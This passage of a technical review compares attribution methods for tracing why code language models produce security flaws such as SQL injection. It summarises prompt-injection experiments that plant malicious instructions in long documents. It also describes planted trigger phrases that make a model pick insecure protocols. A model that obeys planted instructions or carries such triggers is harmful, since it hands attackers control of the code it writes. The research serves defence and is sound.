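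The difference in patterns doesn't establish that conclusion by itself. Code with cross-site scripting usually contains HTML strings and web routes, and code with SQL injection contains queries and database calls, so their rationales would probably differ even if both programs were secure. Comparing each sample with a repaired copy would show whether the pattern comes from the flaw. If the repaired SQL code had the same pattern as the insecure version, the pattern would reflect database code in general rather than the flaw.

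Syntax categories also make this comparison imprecise. In `find_user`, the insecure f-string and the safe query with a placeholder are both strings inside a call to `execute`, so a category such as "string" covers both. Nor does the category show whether an earlier string was a good example or a bad one.

Danas describes the work as a prototype, and it is mostly useful for showing that the method can produce rationales for known security flaws and that these are worth comparing. Any pattern it finds in GPT-2 is a hypothesis about larger models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, reads at most 1,024 tokens, and was never trained to follow instructions, so results from it don't show how a current model responds to a request for secure code, or how a coding agent uses an example in a file it opened an hour ago.

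Reasoning models make this search harder. Han and colleagues found that all six models they tested drafted insecure code early in their reasoning. The smallest set of tokens sufficient to reproduce a flaw in the delivered program would probably be the same line in the draft, which is a correct answer but doesn't help the developer. The reasoning also contains plausible but ineffective candidates. On one benchmark, between 16.7% and 66.7% of the traces behind insecure programs mentioned security terms, depending on the model. GPT-2 doesn't write such reasoning before its code, so studying it can't show how much those mentions matter.

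### From tokens to syntax categories

*On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025) develops the same approach into a general method called CodeQ. Denys Poshyvanyk, who supervised Danas's thesis, co-wrote the paper, and the group presented a later version at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026. The paper doesn't study security, but it is the fullest test so far of greedy rationales for code.

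It is hard to learn much from one token's rationale, so CodeQ combines thousands. It runs the greedy search on every token in a generated program and records the results in a table, with context tokens along one axis and generated tokens along the other. A parser then assigns each token a category from the program's syntax tree, such as loop, conditional, operator or punctuation. For English words, the category is the part of speech. CodeQ merges the table's rows and columns by category, then combines the tables of many programs, for example by taking the median.

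The Python experiments used codeparrot-small, which Hugging Face's *CodeParrot (small)* describes as a GPT-2 model with 110 million parameters, trained to write Python. Palacio and colleagues built four test sets of 100 prompts each from popular GitHub projects. The first set contained functions cut off partway, the second added a description of each function, the third had only the description and the function's first line, and the fourth had only the description. They generated 30 programs from each prompt, 12,000 in total. The user study included a second model, for writing Java tests.

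The search required a fine-tuned copy of the model, as in Vafa and colleagues' work. The copy is a separate download, Semeru Lab's *compatible-codeparrot-small*, so the objection about explaining a different model applies literally.

Indentation, punctuation and general expressions were among the most frequent categories in the rationales, while conditionals and assertions were less common. Palacio and colleagues suggest that the model relies too much on tokens with little meaning. They may be right, but frequency is weak evidence for this, because Python code is so full of indentation and punctuation that even a random selection of tokens would include a lot of both. A fairer measure would compare each category's share of the rationales with its share of the prompts. Indentation also has meaning in Python, since it determines which block a line belongs to and whether an `else` is allowed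 there.

The largest category was "errors", meaning text the parser couldn't read as code. Palacio and colleagues explain that function descriptions often ended up there. When they separated the descriptions from the code and labelled them as English, the overall pattern stayed similar.

A more basic problem for tracing a security flaw is that merging discards each token's position. If the combined table shows that strings tend to depend on earlier strings, the model could be copying unsafe queries from other functions, but it could equally be matching a closing quotation mark to the opening one. The developer needs to know which earlier string was involved, and the table doesn't record that.

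### Whether lower entropy means a clearer explanation

Palacio and colleagues offer a statistical argument for grouping tokens into categories. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, from zero when one outcome is certain to a maximum when all are equally likely. Grouping cut the entropy of their explanations by about half, which they interpret as extracting a clear signal from noisy data.

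But grouping lowers entropy whether or not the groups mean anything. Since every token belongs to exactly one category,

H(token) = H(category) + H(token | category)

where H is entropy and the last term is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the category is known. That term is never negative, so the entropy of the categories can't exceed that of the tokens. Take eight equally likely tokens, which have an entropy of 3 bits. Put any four of them in one group and the rest in another, and the entropy falls to 1 bit. It makes no difference whether the groups are "operators" and "names" or the result of drawing lots.

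So a drop of half is not evidence that the categories are meaningful. A useful control would shuffle the tokens among categories of the same sizes and measure the drop again. If the real categories produced a much larger drop than the shuffled ones, they would at least match some structure in the rationales. A better test would be whether the categories predict which prompt edits change the output.

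The reported entropy is also puzzlingly high. It is still about 9.9 bits after grouping, but a distribution over CodeQ's 30 categories can have at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. The figure must describe something else, which makes the halving harder to interpret.

### Comparing rationales with human reasons

Palacio and colleagues also asked programmers which tokens they thought had led to a prediction. The study used five examples of Python completion and five of Java test generation, some with errors in the generated code. Forty-three people completed it, and the researchers analyzed responses from 37 of them, a mix of developers and researchers.

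The overlap with CodeQ's rationales was low. Palacio and colleagues measured it with the Jaccard score, which divides the number of tokens two sets share by the number of distinct tokens in the two sets combined. The score was 0.074 for completion and 0.306 for tests. Two sets of seven tokens that share one token would score 0.077.

Palacio and colleagues interpret the low scores as a gap between the model's reasoning and human reasoning, which assumes that the rationales accurately reflect the model. Irrelevant tokens in the rationales would also lower the scores, and so would ties. In the running example, a programmer who named B as the cause would have no overlap with a rationale that contained only A, even though both functions have the same effect on the model. The low scores do show that a programmer's guess cannot replace an attribution method, or at least that one of the two is often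 wrong.

When the participants then saw the explanations, 78% found those for Python completion informative, but only 52% found the diagrams easy to read. About 56% thought CodeQ would help debug a model. The participants gave opinions but didn't use the explanations to change a prompt or fix any code, so the study didn't test whether a rationale helps someone remove a flaw.

### What the search costs

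Palacio and colleagues say they use rationales partly because Shapley values, which average a token's contribution over all orders of adding tokens, take too much computation for large evaluations. The usual estimator, KernelSHAP, makes 2p + 2,048 model calls by default to explain one prediction from p tokens, or 3,048 calls for 500 tokens.

Greedy search tries 500 tokens in its first round, 499 in the second, and so on. A rationale of m tokens takes

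pm − m(m − 1)/2

calls. With 500 tokens, six rounds take 2,985 calls and seven take 3,479, so the greedy search needs more calls than KernelSHAP once the rationale has seven tokens. That is about the average length Vafa and colleagues found on their short passages. On longer stories the average was 17.9, and a rationale of 18 tokens from a 500-token prompt would take 8,847 calls.

The number of tokens per call also matters. A greedy call gives the model only the few tokens in the candidate rationale, whereas a KernelSHAP call includes about half the prompt on average. Finding a seven-token rationale with greedy search means processing roughly 14,000 tokens, against about 760,000 for KernelSHAP. Greedy search still processes fewer tokens for any rationale shorter than 57 tokens. Vafa and colleagues timed a search at 0.30 seconds when the model received only the selected tokens and 1.22 seconds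 when it received the full text with the rest masked.

The comparison leaves out the fine-tuning, which KernelSHAP doesn't require, and Palacio and colleagues say that both the fine-tuning and the search take a lot of compute. Whether rationales take less compute overall therefore depends on how many predictions the experimenter wants to explain. Neither method is necessary for one flaw in a prompt with a few natural parts, because the experimenter can compute the margin for every combination of parts. Ten parts have only 1,024 combinations. The three parts in the running example have eight, and their margins show that A and B are interchangeable.

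## Score every part of the prompt: removal, Shapley values, gradients and attention

A rationale identifies parts of the prompt that are enough to produce the flaw, but it doesn't measure how much each part matters. Scoring methods do this by giving every part a number. Removal scores and Shapley values are computed by running the model on edited prompts, while gradients and attention weights come from the model's internal computations. These methods can give very different scores for the same flaw, even in a prompt as small as the running example.

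### Removing one part at a time

The simplest method deletes one part from the full prompt and measures how far the security margin falls:

removal score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

N is the set of all removable parts, and v(S) is the margin when the prompt contains only the parts in S. With p parts, the method requires scoring p + 1 prompts. It also works with the vulnerability rate in place of the margin, so someone who sees only the model's text can use it, but scoring each prompt then requires generating many programs.

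In the running example, the margin is 2 for the full prompt. Removing `find_order` (A) leaves it at 2, and so does removing `find_invoice` (B). Removing the comment that asks for a one-liner (C) lowers it to 1. The removal scores are 0, 0 and 1. They miss the influence of the two insecure functions because when one is removed, the other keeps the margin at 2. A developer who trusted these scores would delete only the comment, and the f-string's probability would fall from 88% to 73%.

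This error is common in long prompts. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) planted the same malicious instruction five times in each long document and used several methods to find the passages responsible for the model's wrong answer. On one dataset, only 17% of the passages that removal ranked in the top five contained planted text.

The reverse test starts from an empty prompt and adds one part alone. It gives A and B a score of 2 each and C a score of 1, so it finds both functions. It fails when parts work only in combination. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from one text comparing Alice with Bob and another comparing Bob with Charlie, and neither text is enough alone. In code, one file might define a helper that pastes text into queries, and a comment elsewhere might contain an instruction to use that helper. Removal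 detects both parts in these cases because deleting either one changes the result. The two tests fail in opposite situations, and running both takes only 2p + 2 scored prompts.

Deleting parts in pairs is another way to detect redundancy. Removing A and B together lowers the margin from 2 to 0, although removing either alone doesn't change it. A prompt with 20 parts has 190 pairs, and testing them all is practical with the margin but rarely with the vulnerability rate.

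### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a prompt, the calculation adds the parts one by one, notes how much each raises the margin when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. The running example has six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
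| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever insecure function is added first gets the full 2, so the functions share it on average. The three scores sum to 3, the change in margin from −1 with no parts to 2 with all of them. Removal scores don't have to add up to this change, and here they sum to 1.

Many orders place the same parts before a given one, so the usual formula groups them:

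φᵢ = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i. For A, those sets are the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, and the formula gives 1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1.

Deleting A alone does not change the margin, even though A has a Shapley value of 1. The value is A's share of the credit, which shrinks as the number of interchangeable parts grows. If the file had ten functions like `find_order` instead of two, each would score 0.2 and the comment would still score 1. A reader of the ranking would blame the comment first, although the ten functions together account for twice as much. Adding up the scores of similar parts before ranking them avoids this.

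The Shapley values also depend on whether v is the margin or the f-string's probability. With the probability, they are about 22 percentage points each for A and B and 18 for C, so the comment now looks less important than either function. C adds 1 to the margin in every order, but that 1 raises the probability less when the f-string is already likely.

Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring all 2^p combinations of a prompt's p parts. For longer prompts, researchers average over a few random orders instead. With e orders, this takes about e × p scored prompts, or 4,000 for 200 parts and 20 orders. In the running example, A adds either 2 or 0 in any one order, and its exact value is 1. Its average is typically off by about 0.45 over five random orders and by about 0.22 over 20. It helps to run each order backwards as well. In the example, the order A, B, C and its reverse are enough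 to give the exact values of 1, 1 and 1.

### Why experimenters score whole units

All these methods can score single tokens, but for code, scoring whole sentences, comments or functions usually makes more sense. As with rationales, the prompt is still ordinary code after a whole unit is removed, and the developer gets an answer they can act on. Scoring units also takes far less computation, because eight units have only 256 combinations, compared with 2²⁰⁰ for 200 tokens.

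A score for a large unit, such as a whole function, doesn't show which part of it mattered. A high score for `find_order` could come from its f-string or just from the presence of another database function. To find out, an experimenter can score the functions first and then the lines of the highest-scoring one, or replace the query in `find_order` with a secure one.

### FeatureSHAP

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP, a tool that works on such units. GPT-4.1-mini splits a written request into pieces, and the tool checks that joining them reproduces the request exactly. For source code, a parser separates the function's first line and each of its top-level statements. FeatureSHAP then deletes units, has the model generate again, and compares the new output with the original output.

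The comparison needs only text. For code it uses CodeBLEU, a similarity score based on shared word sequences, syntax and the flow of data between variables. Vitale and colleagues prefer this to a pass-or-fail test because both outputs may fail and so get the same score. But CodeBLEU, like other similarity scores, is a poor guide to security. To trace a flaw, the vulnerability rate over several samples would be a better measure, and it also varies by degrees.

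FeatureSHAP uses the scoring rule from *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), which applies it to tokens. A part's score is the average similarity of the outputs from prompts that contain the part, minus the average for prompts that lack it. The sample always includes every prompt with exactly one part missing, and the sampling ratio determines how many other combinations to add. Vitale and colleagues set this ratio to 0, so their tool tried about seven altered prompts per code-generation task. Exact Shapley values for seven parts would require 128 prompts.

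At that setting, FeatureSHAP ranks parts exactly as removal does, despite its name. In the running example, with the margin in place of similarity, the rule gives A and B −0.5 each and C 1 before rescaling. The tool would therefore miss both insecure functions. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that testing additional combinations improved on removing one part at a time only when the ratio reached about 0.4, which for seven units would mean roughly 50 altered prompts.

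To test fidelity, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as a claim about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and measured its share of the total score. On code generation with four models, the sentence's average share was 1.0% to 2.9% with FeatureSHAP, 4.4% to 10.2% with TokenSHAP, and 16.1% to 18.0% with random scores. In a harder version, the extra sentence came from another programming task. Its share was 0.9% to 2.5% with FeatureSHAP and 1.4% to 2.8% when GPT-5-mini was prompted to assign the scores directly.

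These results are less impressive than they look. Vitale and colleagues kept only the cases where adding the sentence left the model's output exactly the same. Deleting the sentence restores a prompt that gives the same output, so its removal score is bound to be the lowest possible. (The averages are slightly above zero, perhaps because of ties or small differences between runs.) TokenSHAP has no such guarantee, because it deletes the sentence one token at a time and can garble it. The test also can't detect low scores for parts that matter, which are the more worrying error when tracing a security flaw.

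The savings in time and money are clearer. With GPT-4.1-nano, explaining one generated program took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP. The splitting step is fairly stable. Over ten runs on the same request, the most common split appeared 86% of the time on average, but only twice for some requests.

Vitale and colleagues also showed six explanations to 37 people from their academic network, nearly half of them PhD students. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. Participants judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted parts matched their own view of what was important, so a convincing but wrong explanation could have scored just as well. One participant worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements and overlook the others, which is a danger for security because the overlooked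 requirement is often the important one.

In the paper's earlier preprint, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also warn that related parts of code, such as a function's description and its first line, can distort Shapley values by spreading importance across those parts.

### Searching a long prompt

A coding agent's prompt can contain hundreds of functions. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, handle long prompts by fitting a simple model to the results of random deletions. ContextCite works like this:

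1. Keep or delete each part at random, with equal chances.
2. Use teacher forcing to get the probability P of the original output given the remaining parts.
3. Repeat, typically a few dozen times.
4. Fit a weight wᵢ for each part, so that log(P / (1 − P)) ≈ b + w₁z₁ + … + w_p z_p, where zᵢ is 1 if part i was present and 0 if not.

Each part's weight is its score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero, which suits outputs that depend on only a few parts. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. With just 32 random deletions, ContextCite traced the answer to two sentences, whose combined effect was roughly the sum of their separate effects.

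The scores show which parts of the prompt caused the output, whether or not those parts support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that this is useful when a model misreads its sources. If a model wrote an f-string because it misread a security guide in the prompt, a search for text that recommends f-strings would find nothing, but ContextCite could still find the guide.

For a flaw, the security margin can replace log(P / (1 − P)). In the running example, the best linear fit to all eight margins without the penalty gives A, B and C a weight of 1 each, the same as their Shapley values. But it misses each margin by 0.5, because a sum of separate effects can't represent two parts that substitute for each other.

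More repetition makes this much worse. Suppose again that the file has ten interchangeable insecure functions. Random deletion removes all ten only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so 64 attempts have about a 6% chance of removing all ten even once. The other 94% of the time, the functions appear to have no effect. Sampled Shapley values don't have this problem, since every order starts from the prompt with no parts.

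TracLLM (Wang et al., USENIX Security 2025) narrows the search in stages. It divides the prompt into groups of neighbouring passages, scores each group as a unit, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until every remaining group is a single passage. With 200 passages and K = 5, it scores eight groups of 25, then ten groups of about 13, and so on for six rounds. With 20 random orders per round, it scores about 1,160 prompts, compared with 4,000 for ordinary sampled Shapley values. The prompts also get shorter as the search discards passages.

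Wang and colleagues change the scoring in two ways. They average only the largest 20% of a group's contributions, reasoning that most orders reveal little about the group. In the running example, with enough orders, A and B then score 2 each and C scores 1, so the two functions no longer split the credit. They also run the search with three scoring methods (removal, adding a part alone, and Shapley values) and take each passage's highest score.

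The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions about long documents. Each document contained the malicious instruction five times. Precision is the share of the five chosen passages that contained planted text.

| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 9 |
| Removal | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 0.72 | 411 |
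| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |

Giving the model each passage alone was the fastest successful method. It did as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, because any one of the planted instructions was enough to cause the wrong answer. When a model copies insecure code from its prompt, one copy may often be enough too, so this method is worth trying first. When the attack needed two separate texts, TracLLM found 95% of the planted passages, while testing each passage alone found 14%.

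A project may contain more bad examples than the search can return. Wang and colleagues therefore delete the K passages found and search again, repeating until the output changes. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.1 searches on average. To check the explanations, they also removed the five top-ranked passages. With three planted instructions, this reduced the attack's success rate on MuSiQue from 77% to 3%.

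A simpler method is to ask the model which passages it used. GPT-4o did this with a precision of 0.74 on the same documents, but its precision fell to 0.56 when Wang and colleagues added instructions not to cite the malicious text. A comment in a repository could mislead a coding assistant in the same way.

TracLLM can work without probabilities by comparing output texts, and it did about as well with GPT-4o-mini as with the open models. To trace insecure code, the experimenter would have to replace that comparison with a security test, for the same reason as with FeatureSHAP.

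### Gradients and the choice of baseline

An experimenter with access to the model's weights can use gradients to score each token without deleting any of the prompt. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how fast the margin changes as those numbers change slightly, and one forward and one backward pass compute it for every token.

Plain gradients have the same blind spot as removal. To see this, imagine that each part of the running example could be present to any degree from 0 to 1. One formula that fits all eight margins is

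F(a, b, c) = −1 + 2(a + b − ab) + c

The gradient for A is 2(1 − b). With the full prompt, b is 1, so the gradient is 0. Slightly strengthening or weakening A makes no difference while B is fully present.

Integrated gradients fix this by starting from a baseline input x′, moving in a straight line to the real input x, and adding up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

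If the baseline has none of the three parts, A and B increase together along the path. A's score is then the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1. B and C also score 1. As with Shapley values, the scores sum to the difference in output between the real input and the baseline.

The baseline determines what the scores measure. If the experimenter starts from a prompt that already contains B, then A scores 0, B scores 0 and C scores 1, just as with removal. Common baselines are all zeros or a neutral filler token. A more useful baseline for a flaw would be the same prompt with secure queries in `find_order` and `find_invoice`, because the scores would then measure the effect of the insecure style, not the effect of having database functions at all. The two versions usually differ in length, so the experimenter has to pad one to align the tokens.

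An integral over 50 points takes 50 forward and backward passes whether the prompt has 20 tokens or 2,000, although long prompts need a lot of memory. Errors typically come from the path. For example, the embedding halfway between a filler token and `execute` matches no token, so the model's response to it may mean little. The method also needs a score that changes smoothly, which the margin does and the vulnerability rate doesn't. Gradients are therefore of little use for explaining a missing check unless the experimenter can write down the check's likely first tokens.

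Gradients did poorly in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which used a plain version that adds up the absolute sizes of the gradients in each passage. They attribute the poor result to noise in long prompts. Using absolute sizes also discards the sign, so a comment that discourages f-strings could score as high as one that encourages them. The experiment didn't include integrated gradients.

Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, applied a method related to integrated gradients to code models such as CodeT5. The method averages over randomly drawn baselines, so the result depends less on any one of them. The tasks were repairing, reviewing, translating and generating code, and did not include security. The models appeared to recognise grammar and structure, but they overlooked important tokens and were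 sensitive to small changes in the input.

### Influence that passes through earlier output

The prompt can affect a flaw indirectly, through code the model has already written. For example, a request may lead the model to open an f-string, which makes the model likely to paste a variable into it. If an experimenter holds the earlier output fixed, as in teacher forcing, the variable's scores leave out the request's influence on the choice to open an f-string.

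Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DeciX*, try to include this indirect influence. Their method makes 500 copies of the input, replaces a random 20% of the tokens in each, and records which tokens of the original output survive. For each output token k, it then fits

P(token k survives) = σ(θₖ₁x₁ + … + θₖₚxₚ + ωₖyₖ₋₁)

where σ turns a sum into a probability, xⱼ is 1 if input token j is intact, and yₖ₋₁ is 1 if the previous output token survived. Finally, it divides the weight ωₖ among the input tokens in proportion to their influence on the previous output token. The method needs only the model's text, so Chen and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-3.5.

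The paper describes the method as causal inference, which is only partly justified. The input replacements are random, so a link from an input token to an output token reflects cause and effect. But the experimenter doesn't vary the output tokens, so two neighbouring ones may both stay in the output only because they depend on the same word in the request. The method also links each output token only to the one just before it, whereas each token a language model writes can depend on all the output before it.

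### Attention weights

Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and for each new token a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it:

a(j, i) = exp(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qⱼ · kₘ / √d)

Here a(j, i) is the weight that token j gives to token i, and q and k are lists of d numbers that the head computes from the tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues turn these weights into a score by averaging them over all heads and layers, then adding up the averages for the tokens in each part. This method needs access to the model's internals but no edited prompts, since an ordinary run already computes the weights.

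An attention weight shows where a head takes information from, but not how that information affects the output. Suppose `find_order` had used a placeholder. The model might attend to it just as strongly while writing the new query, since a neighbouring function is a good guide to the project's style. The attention score would then be the same, even though the function would now make the flaw less likely. The weights also don't compare the f-string with an alternative (a foil), so they can't separate the reasons for using an f-string from the reasons for writing a query at all.

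Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in text classifiers often disagreed with gradients, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation, and that finding alternative weights for one example at a time doesn't prove the model's own weights are meaningless. Both papers mostly concern small classifiers that predate today's code models.

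Liu and colleagues decided against using attention for code because different heads and layers focus on different things, and it isn't clear which of them matter for a prediction. The best evidence for attention comes from Chen and colleagues, who deleted the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the output changed, which should take few deletions if the explanation is good.

| Method | CodeBERT, translating Java to C# | PyGPT2, completing Python |
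|---|---|---|
| AttCAT | 11.32 | 4.98 |
| Self-Attn | 11.41 | 5.45 |
| DeciX | 11.49 | 5.55 |
| SHAP | 12.42 | 8.03 |
| Random order | 13.42 | 9.07 |

The two attention-based methods, AttCAT and Self-Attn, did slightly better than DeciX and clearly better than SHAP, an estimator of Shapley values. This is some evidence for using attention, but not for using raw attention weights alone, because AttCAT combines them with gradients and the model's internal features. The comparison with SHAP is unfair because Chen and colleagues gave it the tokens' ID numbers as input values, even though they argue that those numbers have no relation to meaning.

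This evidence suggests that raw attention is a reasonable way to shortlist parts of the prompt to delete, but not to decide which of them caused the flaw.

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) presents an interactive tool for code that shows each generated token's probability, its most likely alternatives and the earlier tokens it attended to. The tool can group these by expression, statement, line or block. It also calculates "attention mass", the average attention a generated token receives from later ones. The formula divides every token's total by the same number, which favours early tokens because more tokens come after them. Esmaeili and Fard call attention alone an incomplete proxy for how a model decides.

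TokenScope's most useful feature for tracing a flaw may be branching, which lets the user replace a generated token and have the model continue from there. In the running example, replacing the `f` with a plain quotation mark would show whether the model then writes a placeholder or appends the name with a plus sign. Branching tests the effect of an earlier output token directly, whereas DeciX only estimates it. TokenScope needs open weights, and its grouping of code works only for Python. Esmaeili and Fard demonstrate it on a small sorting function and don't measure whether its explanations are accurate.

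### Which methods researchers have tried on insecure code

Few of these methods have been tested on real security flaws. Cicalese and colleagues tested removal on them by deleting phrases, and Danas's thesis tested greedy rationalization. The published evaluations of FeatureSHAP, ContextCite, TracLLM and TokenScope don't include vulnerable code. TracLLM's tests are the closest, since they trace harmful output to planted text, but that output was mostly wrong answers to questions.

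Chen and colleagues tested DeciX on insecure code whose flaws they had planted. They trained a small model, DeepAPI, so that a phrase about creating an SSL connection led it to choose SSLv3, an outdated protocol vulnerable to interception. A second phrase, about AES encryption, led it to choose ECB mode, which can reveal patterns in the encrypted data. For both flaws, DeciX gave the links between trigger and insecure code an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.02 for ordinary pairs of input and output tokens.

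Planting the flaw means the right answer is known, but it also makes the task easier, because training tied one phrase firmly to one piece of code. An ordinary flaw may depend weakly on many parts of the prompt and on the model's habits. Both planted flaws are unsafe choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether DeciX can explain a missing check.

### Choosing a method

The suggestions below follow from how the methods work, as nobody has compared them on the same set of insecure programs.

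| Access to the model | Prompt | Unsafe-choice flaw | Missing-check flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Up to about 10 parts | Remove each part, then likely pairs, and compare vulnerability rates | The same |
| Text only | Long | TracLLM's search, with a security test to score the output | The same, with more samples |
| Probabilities for supplied text | Up to about 10 parts | Exact Shapley values of the security margin | Exact Shapley values, if the check has a predictable form; otherwise vulnerability rates |
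| Probabilities for supplied text | Long | Each part alone, then TracLLM; ContextCite if the prompt has little repetition | TracLLM with vulnerability rates |
| Open weights | Long, with token-level detail needed | Integrated gradients of the margin, then removal of the top parts | Attention or gradients only for a shortlist, then removal |

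## Test the attribution by editing the wording of the request

A high attribution score for a phrase in the request supports the hypothesis that the phrase led the model to write the flaw. If it did, changing the phrase should make the flaw less common, while changing an unrelated phrase of the same length should make little difference. An edit test checks this by generating new code from each edited request. Removal scores also come from edits, but they don't show how much any edit of that size would have changed the output.

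### How to run an edit test

Suppose a developer sends the request below to a model. The request and its results are invented. Flask is a Python framework for building websites.

> Write a Flask page that finds a customer by name. Use the name exactly as the visitor typed it. Sort the matches by date, newest first.

The resulting page is open to SQL injection, and an attribution method gives the second sentence the highest score. The test has four steps:

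1. Generate many programs from the unedited request and calculate the vulnerability rate.
2. Delete the suspect sentence, leave everything else alone, and generate the same number of programs.
3. Do the same with control edits. One control deletes a different sentence of similar length, and another rewords the suspect sentence without changing its meaning.
4. Compare each rate with that of the unedited request, counting only programs that still work.

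| Request | Programs with SQL injection, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 60 |
| Without "Use the name exactly as the visitor typed it" | 35 |
| With that sentence reworded as "Search for the name just as the visitor entered it" | 61 |
| Without "Sort the matches by date, newest first" | 58 |

Deleting the suspect sentence lowers the rate by 25 points (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 38). The controls barely change the rate, so the content of the sentence probably matters.

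More controls make the comparison stronger. Suppose an experimenter makes m control edits, and b of them change the rate at least as much as the suspect edit does. If the suspect phrase is no different from the others, the probability of it ranking that high is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

With 19 controls and none that large, p is 1/20, or 5%.

Counting only working programs excludes cases where a deletion removes the database query, and the injection with it.

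If the rate stays the same, the phrase may still have contributed, because a request can contain the same cue twice, as with `find_order` and `find_invoice` in the running example.

### Why one program per request is too few

A program generated before a prompt edit and one generated after it can differ by chance. If the flaw appears half the time, exactly one of the two programs will contain it in half of all trials, even when the edit has no effect.

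A temperature of 0 removes most of this noise on the experimenter's own hardware, but less of it on a commercial service. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using it. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding, and a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code in each experiment at temperature 0. All were correct and differed only in details such as variable names and comments. Still, a single run can't show whether an edit caused a difference. Alternating edited and unedited requests also helps, because any change in the service then affects both.

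Averages over many tasks are much more stable than results for one request. In *The Illusion of Safety*, each model's overall rate of runtime violations varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across three rounds of generation at temperature 1. Individual tasks could still have switched between safe and unsafe across those rounds.

### How much harmless rewording changes

The reworded control matters because a model may respond to wording as well as meaning. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* tested this with 660 Python requests and two variants of each that kept the meaning. One variant changed the vocabulary and sentence structure, and the other reordered the information. With the most precise requests, 13.6% of working programs had an access-control flaw, compared with 12.4% and 13.7% for their two variants. With vague and partly contradictory requests for the same tasks, the rate was 49.8%.

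The same change from precise to vague made almost no difference to the category that includes injection flaws, where the rates were 31.3% and 30.8%. The researchers suggest that joining strings is the most direct way to fulfill a clear request, so clarity alone doesn't prevent the flaw. Vague wording is therefore a plausible explanation for a missing permission check but a weak one for SQL injection. The vague requests left out many details at once, so the experiment doesn't show which missing detail mattered.

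The average can stay steady while the rates of particular flaws change more. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) scores how consistently vulnerabilities recurred across four rewrites of each request that kept its meaning. With CodeQL as the detector, GPT-5.2 scored 49.7% on the original wording and between 23.9% and 45.0% on the rewrites. For Gemini 3 Flash, the scores ranged from 23.7% to 83.3%. Rewording that keeps the meaning can therefore considerably affect the output of even recent commercial models, and without a reworded control, a tester could mistake this for an effect of meaning.

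### Deleting one phrase at a time

Cicalese and colleagues ran the largest deletion experiment on insecure code. They took their 150 requests from *LLMSecEval* (Tony, Mutas and colleagues, 2023), a collection built for testing the security of generated code. They used a parser to divide each sentence into grammatical constituents, such as noun phrases and subordinate clauses, then deleted one constituent at a time, which produced 4,320 variants, or about 29 per request. They used each variant to ask for a program once each in C, Java and Python, making 12,960 prompts.

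Three open models, Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) and Athene-V2 72B, wrote one program for each variant and one for each original request. CodeQL then scanned the programs, and any program with at least one detected weakness counted as vulnerable.

Most of the evidence comes from Python. CodeQL flagged 39% to 45% of the Python programs written from variants, 8% to 10% of the Java programs, and under 0.5% of the C programs. Within Python, the rate rose steadily as the removed phrase came from a later sentence. The next table gives the vulnerability rates, with risk ratios in brackets. A risk ratio is the rate for one group of variants divided by the rate for all the others.

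| Sentence that lost a phrase | Qwen 2.5 | Phi-4 | Athene-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 56.5% (1.28) | 54.9% (1.25) | 49.0% (1.30) |
| Third | 70.5% (1.64) | 72.4% (1.71) | 68.6% (1.90) |
| Fourth | 75.4% (1.71) | 71.5% (1.63) | 67.1% (1.78) |
| Fifth | 84.8% (1.89) | 80.3% (1.80) | 71.2% (1.84) |
| Sixth | 100% (2.21) | 100% (2.22) | 86.4% (2.22) |

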